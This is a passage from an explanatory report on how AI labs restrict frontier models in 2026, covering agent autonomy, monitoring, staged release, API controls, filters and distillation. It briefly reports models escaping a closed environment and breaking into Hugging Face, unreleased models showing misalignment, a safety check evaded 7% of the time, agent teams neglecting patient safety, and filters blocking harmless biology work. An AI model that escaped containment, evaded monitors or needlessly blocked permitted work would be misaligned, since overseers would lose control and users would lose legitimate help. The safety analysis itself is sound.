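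Restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow the lab. In August, OpenAI restricted its unreleased model Astra to more secure environments. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop.

### How much autonomy agents have in 2026

People are giving agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns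 compared with 5% for new users, which suggests many of them were still watching.

Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of actions by agents that customers built through its API, and judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible. People were less often involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

The growth inside OpenAI has been faster. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and at the busiest moment of a typical day, over two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents working. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured OpenAI's agent use by what it would cost at API prices.

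Agents now finish more of this work unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though researchers had also changed what they delegated. Results vary a lot by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A lab might reasonably let Heron watch a training run alone but require an engineer's approval before it changes that software.

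Outside the labs, more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had delegated a task that would take a person more than eight hours, though this figure is approximate because a model estimated the hours.

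### Why teams of agents acted less safely

Running more agents raises *N*, and it may also raise *p*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to teams of agents that all ran on the same model. In one job, a manager and eight coders had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

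It couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A missed case was fatal, but the teams put more weight on cost than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only 1 to 5 points with the two least capable models. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A lab therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests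 of the same team on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Each coder looked after its own part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it once they noticed. Across the models, the gap on the sepsis task averaged about 24 points, and differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. These differences explained the gap in the news task much less clearly.

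Having agents chat as a group and review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This is awkward for a lab that hopes to make agents safer by giving each one a narrow job, because the narrow jobs were part of the problem and the remedy gave one agent wider permissions.

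All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers had deliberately set conflicting goals. The study is good evidence that teams can neglect safety when nobody is responsible for it, but it doesn't show that teams are more likely to deceive people or escape their restrictions.

### The price of supervision

At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, watching every agent in real time would take nearly six people for each researcher, so labs leave most of the watching to other models. At OpenAI, this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, though the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers and didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If monitored work took up 30% of a lab's computing, the monitoring would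 use another 6%.

People still have to respond to alarms. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That requires staff on call, and false alarms will sometimes stop useful work.

Asking for approval takes time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Among business customers, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than other users, though the two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to approvals.

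### Approval by habit

Approvals only raise *q* if people read what they approve. People gradually stop paying attention, and this approval fatigue appears to be severe. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, though this alone proves little because most of the actions are probably harmless. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve an obviously dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when testers had already seen 50 or more requests.

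Anthropic sells the product and benefits if agents run for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which they might have guarded more carefully. But these two facts don't easily explain such a large difference.

Suppose Heron's agents take 100,000 actions a week and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes ten dangerous actions a week. People who catch 13.6% of them let between eight and nine through, and a check that catches 89% lets about one through. If use doubles every month, the same check will let nearly nine through each week after three months. A lab that keeps expanding its use of agents has to keep improving its checks to prevent more dangerous actions from getting through.

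People pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Still, Heron's lab would probably get more from asking an engineer two or three important questions a day than a hundred trivial ones.

### Pressure to lift the limits

Customers pay for agents that work without interruption. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes usage-based pricing that lets customers spend more as they find more value, so an agent that works all night brings in more revenue than one that stops in the evening to wait for permission. Labs' own staff also want autonomous agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

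Users can often remove limits themselves. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. A lab can stop its own staff from doing this, but its executives can lift a limit as quickly as they imposed it. Anthropic believes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If the lab lifted all of Heron's limits on a Friday, Heron could be doing far more unsupervised work by Monday without any new training.

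Limits can also fail while they are in force. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check with examples designed to evade it. The check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) review research and commercial products and conclude that the risks grow as people give up more control. A model's false statement may mislead its reader, but an agent that acts on the same mistake can cause a chain of further errors. Someone can also hijack an agent to extract confidential information, then use that information against its owner or to choose new victims. They oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and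 they fear that such agents could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people with some control.

Much depends on those three words. The highest level in the paper's table includes any agent that writes and runs new code, which would cover ordinary coding agents. If full autonomy depends on the constraints instead, Heron can write any amount of code inside a sealed environment without being fully autonomous.

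Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggest two exceptions. Some work may be so complex that a person who steps in makes it worse, and a closed environment may keep an agent's mistakes from affecting anyone outside. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. The experiment on dangerous commands supports this, because a person who approves almost everything has little control in practice. The experiment doesn't address the worry that an agent could stop people from intervening at all.

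The exception for closed environments also depends on the environment staying closed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed environment.

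## What does releasing a model later or to fewer users achieve?

Limiting Heron's autonomy restricts what it can do unsupervised but doesn't stop a person from using it to cause harm. The lab can lower that risk by choosing when Heron goes on sale and who gets it first. Staged release means releasing a model in steps, either to more people or in larger versions each time.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, because the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

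OpenAI and outside researchers studied the model between stages. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

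The nine months therefore produced a detector and some reassurance. It isn't clear that waiting prevented any misuse, because there may have been little to prevent. OpenAI also lost control of the timing in August, after a six-month head start, when two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

### How a limited release lowers risk

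Releasing a model to fewer users reduces the number of attempts at misuse. Suppose one Heron user in 100,000 wants to break into other people's computers (an invented figure). Ten million users would include about 100 such people, while 5,000 engineers would probably include none, even before the lab checked who they were.

But any organisation with access could let an outsider in. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic investigated possible unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview when only about 50 organisations were testing it, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Such a leak is less serious than theft of the weights, because the lab can cut off an intruder who uses its servers.

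A limited release also gives defenders time. If Heron is good at finding flaws in software, its owners can use Heron to repair them before attackers have the same tool. In the earlier example, delaying a model achieved nothing when the safeguard work needed the new model. A limited release avoids this problem because defenders can use the model while everyone else waits.

### Who decided to hold back in 2026

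Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

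The general public had to wait for better safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. By 12 June it was selling Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model, to the public. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the decision was less sudden than it looks. But Anthropic set the condition for release and also decided that the condition had been met.

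In November, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were again too weak because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches. The article conflates this pause with the six-week delay to pretraining, but the pause on general release has no set length and lasts until the classifiers improve.

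| Model | Who decided | What they held back | What ended the hold, or will end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | General release | Stronger safeguards, introduced with Fable 5 in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government, by order | All customer access | The government relaxed its controls |
| GPT-5.6, June | US government, by request | Release beyond selected partners | Further testing, followed by public release on 9 July |
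| Astra, August | OpenAI | Release and some development | The safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires |
| GLM-5.3, August | Z.ai | Public download of the weights | The end of a two-week period |
| New frontier models, November | Anthropic | General release | Better misuse classifiers |

The order of 12 June covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The government gave no written details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)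 reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide around the end of June.

While in force, the order kept everyone from using the model, including defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry. Suspending all access to a model may prevent misuse, but it also stops anyone from using the model to fix anything in the meantime.

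OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first case in which the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The model went first to 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reported that the government approved access customer by customer. A White House official later insisted that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was formally correct, because an executive order barred mandatory licensing. But the request became public less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done without being asked.

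The hold on Astra is better evidence of that. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI slowed the model's release under its own framework and then told the government.

### How long does the head start last?

Defenders' head start begins when they get the model and ends when anyone can use a comparable one without safeguards. A comparable model that stays on a rival developer's servers only partly reduces the head start, because the developer can still filter requests and ban users. A comparable open-weight model ends it, because nobody can enforce safeguards on the copies or recall them.

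Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Counting from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April, their figures give these dates for an open-weight equivalent:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Expected equivalent of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | About 3 months | July 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
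| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

The cybersecurity figures are the better guide for Glasswing. The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model nearly seven months older. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, independently compared GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

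If these lags held, the head start that began in April was over by early November. It may have lasted longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in ability, and AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump at the same speed. But the gap had been narrowing from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

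The lag also varies with the test. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders who rely on attackers being unable to find a flaw may therefore have less time than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, had a general score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that score. The 64-day gap is the relevant one for defenders, because the other 29 days are the time between Kimi's release and Raschka's calculation.

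Delaying Heron's public release does little to postpone a comparable open-weight model, because other labs do most of their work without Heron. The lab can lengthen defenders' head start only by giving them Heron sooner. Suppose defenders need a month to find and confirm a flaw and two weeks to repair it, and users take three months to install the repair, for a total of four and a half months. If the open-weight model appears after six months, users will have had the repair for six weeks, but if it appears after three, they will be exposed for six weeks.

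### Did defenders use the time?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla attributed 271 of the fixes in one version of Firefox to its tests of the model.

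Progress was much slower for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Most reports were still within the 90 days that the software industry normally allows before publishing a flaw, and some maintainers may have made repairs without announcing them. But other maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

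The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, but outsiders still couldn't check its figures. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, holding it back achieved little, because attackers could already find the same flaws with other models. But Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

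Reporting the flaws could by itself use up the head start. Anthropic estimated that the flaws Mythos Preview had already found in open-source software would include nearly 3,900 serious ones. If it reported the first 530 between the April launch and 22 May, reporting all of them at that pace would take about eleven months. Anthropic may have sped up since, but it would have had to report flaws almost twice as fast to finish within Epoch AI's six to seven months, and that would have left no time for repairs.

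Patches also create a new danger until people install them. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out how to attack anyone still using the old one. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using patches that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The software engineer jyn thinks the remaining hard part is deploying the patches. A head start that produces thousands of patches could leave users who are slow to update worse off if it ends before they install them.

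### What a late release leaves alone

Delaying a model's release doesn't prevent theft of its weights. It may make theft more tempting, since a thief can't get access to a comparable model by opening an account.

Delaying or limiting a release also doesn't protect the lab from its own model. The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, with no customer involved. Altman told a reporter in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. Keeping those models from the public did not limit what they could do inside the lab.

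Delaying releases also leaves the public further behind what labs know. Anthropic's strongest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's capabilities index. That is about six months of progress at the long-run pace, or about three months at the faster pace METR estimates for Anthropic. If research continues at the long-run pace during a six-month pause on releases, the gap doubles.

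While a lab holds back a model, legislators, journalists and outside researchers base their views on older ones and may misjudge how far behind other developers are. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab stops releasing its best models, open-weight models will seem to be catching up even if the real gap hasn't changed.

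### The case for releasing widely

Ordinary use can reveal faults that testers miss. Suppose Heron gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Customers who hold ten million will probably see it about ten times, though somebody still has to notice and report it. Customers also find out when safeguards block harmless work, as many Fable 5 users did.

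The dispute over Fable 5 partly supports this argument. The model had undergone thousands of hours of testing, yet the government learned of a possible bypass within days of the launch. But Anthropic had expected users to find narrow bypasses, and the known examples did no harm. It had also kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and it couldn't have done this if people ran the model on their own computers.

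Wide access to a model can also help defenders more than limited access to a stronger one. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which is publicly available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By comparison, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 serious flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the businesses were fixing their own code and their flaws weren't necessarily serious. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it can't reach all of them through a programme with 200 members.

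When a lab uses customers as testers, some of them discover a fault by being harmed by it. This is acceptable when the harm is small and the lab can correct the model quickly, but it is a poor way to learn whether Heron can help someone make a biological weapon.

The argument is weaker still for open-weight models, because a developer can't remove a fault from the copies people already have. Outside researchers can study these models more closely, and some safety research requires the weights. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. That fault was found after Z.ai had released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security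 partners tested the model for faults.

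## What does restricting API access achieve?

After Heron goes on sale, its lab can still restrict how people use it. Heron runs on the lab's own servers, so every request, whether from the chat app or the API, passes through software the lab controls. The lab can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. These restrictions mostly address misuse and, like limits on agents' autonomy, work more as a safeguard than as a delay.

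### The controls of a hosted service

| Control | What the lab does | How somebody might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Makes customers prove who they are | Stolen documents or a borrowed account |
| Approval for sensitive fields | Allows risky work, such as hacking tests, only for customers it has vetted | A dishonest employee of an approved customer |
| Filters | Checks requests and answers with separate AI systems | Rephrasing a request or splitting it up |
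| Rate limits | Caps how much a customer can use the model | Waiting, or opening more accounts |
| Withholding fine-tuning | Doesn't let customers retrain the model | Prompts that trick the original model |
| Suspending accounts | Cuts off customers who break the rules | A new account under another name |
| Withdrawing the model | Switches it off for everyone outside | Another developer's model |

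Some of these controls, such as rate limits, are weak on their own. In an earlier example, Heron succeeded at one step of a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. If the lab allows each account three attempts a day, an attacker has a 27% chance of success on the first day and 89% by the end of a week. The limit gives the lab a few days to notice the attempts and suspend the account. An attacker with seven accounts reaches 89% in one day, so rate limits work best when identity checks make extra accounts hard to get.

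Fine-tuning is risky because a customer could use it to train Heron to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The customer's training wouldn't change filters that run separately from Heron, so those filters would still catch some of these requests.

Withdrawing a model is the least selective way to restrict access. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everybody, although the government's order concerned only foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A lab that knows more about its customers can comply with such an order while cutting off fewer of them.

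If the lab had published Heron's weights, these controls would not constrain anyone who ran a copy. They could leave out the filters, fine-tune away the refusals and make as many attempts as their computers allowed. A licence could forbid harmful uses but could not prevent them. A lab that might want to tighten its terms later therefore has to keep the weights private from the start.

### One model on two sets of terms

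Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text labs charge by), so a customer can't get past the safeguards by paying more.

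Approving people one field at a time limits the damage when a lab approves the wrong person. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how this worked for the version before Mythos 5.2: scientists in the life sciences programme got safeguards designed for professional research in their field, while all the other safeguards stayed in place. A vaccine researcher's account would then be little help to someone planning a cyberattack. The statement in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) that Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's safeguards is therefore probably a simplification.

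When a filter flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic introduced these "fallbacks" with Fable 5 in June, and it tells users when one happens. Most people lose little from them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss was larger on a coding test in August, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

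A fallback to a weaker model protects less as that model improves. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. If Fable fell back to Opus 5.5, an attacker who defeated Opus's safeguards would have most of the ability the fallback was meant to withhold.

Filters can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, which is one reason Anthropic keeps requests to these models for 30 days by default. For customers who object to this, Anthropic is building a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some approved cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. The decision to approve these customers is more important because they are among those with the fewest filters, and they also leave the fewest records.

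### Vetting people who work in cybersecurity

An attacker and a defender may send the same request, such as asking Heron to check whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. A filter that sees only the text can't reliably tell which of them sent it, so labs also look at who is asking.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and people who do more to prove they are defenders can apply for higher tiers. OpenAI also gave its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government testing centres to examine its abilities and safeguards.

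OpenAI now offers vetted access called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, members must provide extra identification and explain their professional use. The company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and combines them with its other safeguards. That is realistic, since an identity check confirms who someone is but is little help in predicting what they will do later.

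Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, covers its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so a lab can relax the safeguards on a weaker model without giving a customer its strongest one. The main difference from OpenAI's programme is that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations, while OpenAI has a route for individuals. An organisation can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose, but a researcher who works alone may have no organisation to apply through. Some approved defenders also can't afford the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

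### How well do the filters work?

The best published evidence that filters stop harmful requests comes from attempts to defeat them. Testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders competing for rewards found none in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

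These results are good but limited. The second test used single requests and known tricks, while a serious attacker would hold long conversations and invent new tricks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them on a large scale.

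The bypass that led to the June export controls was much narrower. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, and the Amazon technique would score low on it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this criterion, but the criterion is sensible, because withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing about the other models that could write the same demonstration.

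Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The dispute lasted less than three weeks, and the company could apply the new filter to every customer at once. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter raises many false alarms. Suppose people use Heron in 10 million sessions, 100 of which are attacks, and the filter catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 4% of the harmless sessions (invented figures). Only about one in 4,000 of the roughly 400,000 flagged sessions is an attack. The lab can't suspend everyone it flags, and its staff can't read that many conversations. Switching flagged sessions to a weaker model is a reasonable response to such weak evidence.

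Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms by setting Fable 5's filters to block requests that were probably harmless but close to harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only something harmless. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists were affected much more than the average user because most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

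Anthropic has since relaxed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that virology and toxicology remained off limits. If Heron's lab cut its false alarms by the same proportion without missing more attacks, about one flagged session in 600 would be an attack, instead of one in 4,000.

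Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable look for flaws in source code, though not write attacks that exploit them. A fall in blocked requests can therefore mean that a filter has become more accurate or that the lab has decided to allow more. Only greater accuracy is clearly an improvement in safety, and a single percentage doesn't show how much of the drop it accounts for.

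### Distillation

A rival can also use the API for distillation, training its own model to imitate Heron's answers. Heron's reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The copy usually lacks some of Heron's abilities, but the rival avoids much of the work of developing those it gains. The rival can also release the copy without Heron's safeguards.

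Anthropic says distillation often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that it has identified large attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries. The number of accounts matters more than the limit on each. Suppose a rival needs a million answers and can collect 500 a day from each account without attracting attention. This would take almost five and a half years with one account, but only a day with 2,000. If the lab halved the limit, the rival with 2,000 accounts would need two days.

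Labs therefore try to recognise distillation itself. When Fable 5's filters flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the rival collects answers from a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also closed a well-known loophole for new API accounts. Customers had been able to edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the transcript of its reasoning, and distillers used this to extract the reasoning. Distillers with older accounts could still use the loophole with Fable 5.1, but Anthropic planned to close it for everybody with later models.

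Anthropic's plan to limit Fable's help with frontier AI development without telling users was also aimed at rivals. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. Anthropic later replaced the hidden limit with a fallback to an Opus model. A hidden limit is harder for a rival to work around, since the rival may not know it exists. But an honest researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the lab limited it, and may misjudge what the model can do.

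Restrictions like these probably slow the spread of capability a little. They make copying more expensive and the copies worse, and a model trained on Fable's filtered answers sees few direct examples of how to write cyberattacks. But a rival can still use Fable's answers to teach its model general programming, then use its own RL to teach it to attack software. Even distillers whom Anthropic catches get answers from Opus 4.8, its next-best public model at the time. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, but rivals also do their own research, so that gap doesn't show how much they copied.

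Blocking distillation also protects a lab's sales, so a lab would have good reason to do it even if the copies were harmless. This commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

### A safety limit or a shortage of chips?

Labs also restrict access because they don't have enough computing capacity. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported this alongside Altman's statement to employees that week that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs. Readers could easily mistake the limit on subscriptions for part of that slowdown.

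OpenAI turned away new customers for its $200 plan to protect capacity for existing subscribers who used its Astra models, according to an OpenAI employee. Those subscribers kept their access, and the API and cheaper plans stayed open to new customers. The limit was unlikely to be a measure against misuse, since it didn't cover the API.

A restriction caused by a chip shortage ends when the lab gets more chips, while a safety restriction should end when the safeguards are good enough. Another way to tell them apart is whether customers can pay to get past the restriction. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 included both kinds. Because it expected very high demand, the company planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for its use separately, so anyone could get past that limit by paying. But a customer who asked about dangerous biology got a weaker model regardless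 of what they paid, unless Anthropic had approved them for more access.

The two reasons can overlap, because filters and monitoring also use computing power. If Heron's lab has enough chips to monitor only a million users, it may turn away the rest for safety reasons, but it would need more chips to let them in. A chip shortage may also keep out a few attackers by accident, but that protection ends when more chips arrive, even if the safeguards haven't improved.

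### People and models inside the lab

All of these controls apply to outside users, so they don't bind the lab's own staff or a thief who has copied the weights.

Restricting customers' access also does little to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model was less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. If Heron's lab closed its API, its agents would still have the same access to its code and training runs.

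## What have AI labs committed to in writing?

Most of the limits on Heron last only as long as the lab's executives want them to. A written promise is harder to drop quietly, because outsiders can compare it with what the lab does. Labs make most of these promises in their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds. When a model's abilities reach a threshold, the lab has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. How much a framework slows a lab depends on what happens at each threshold, who decides that a model has reached it, and which exceptions the lab has left itself.

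### From a threshold to a halt

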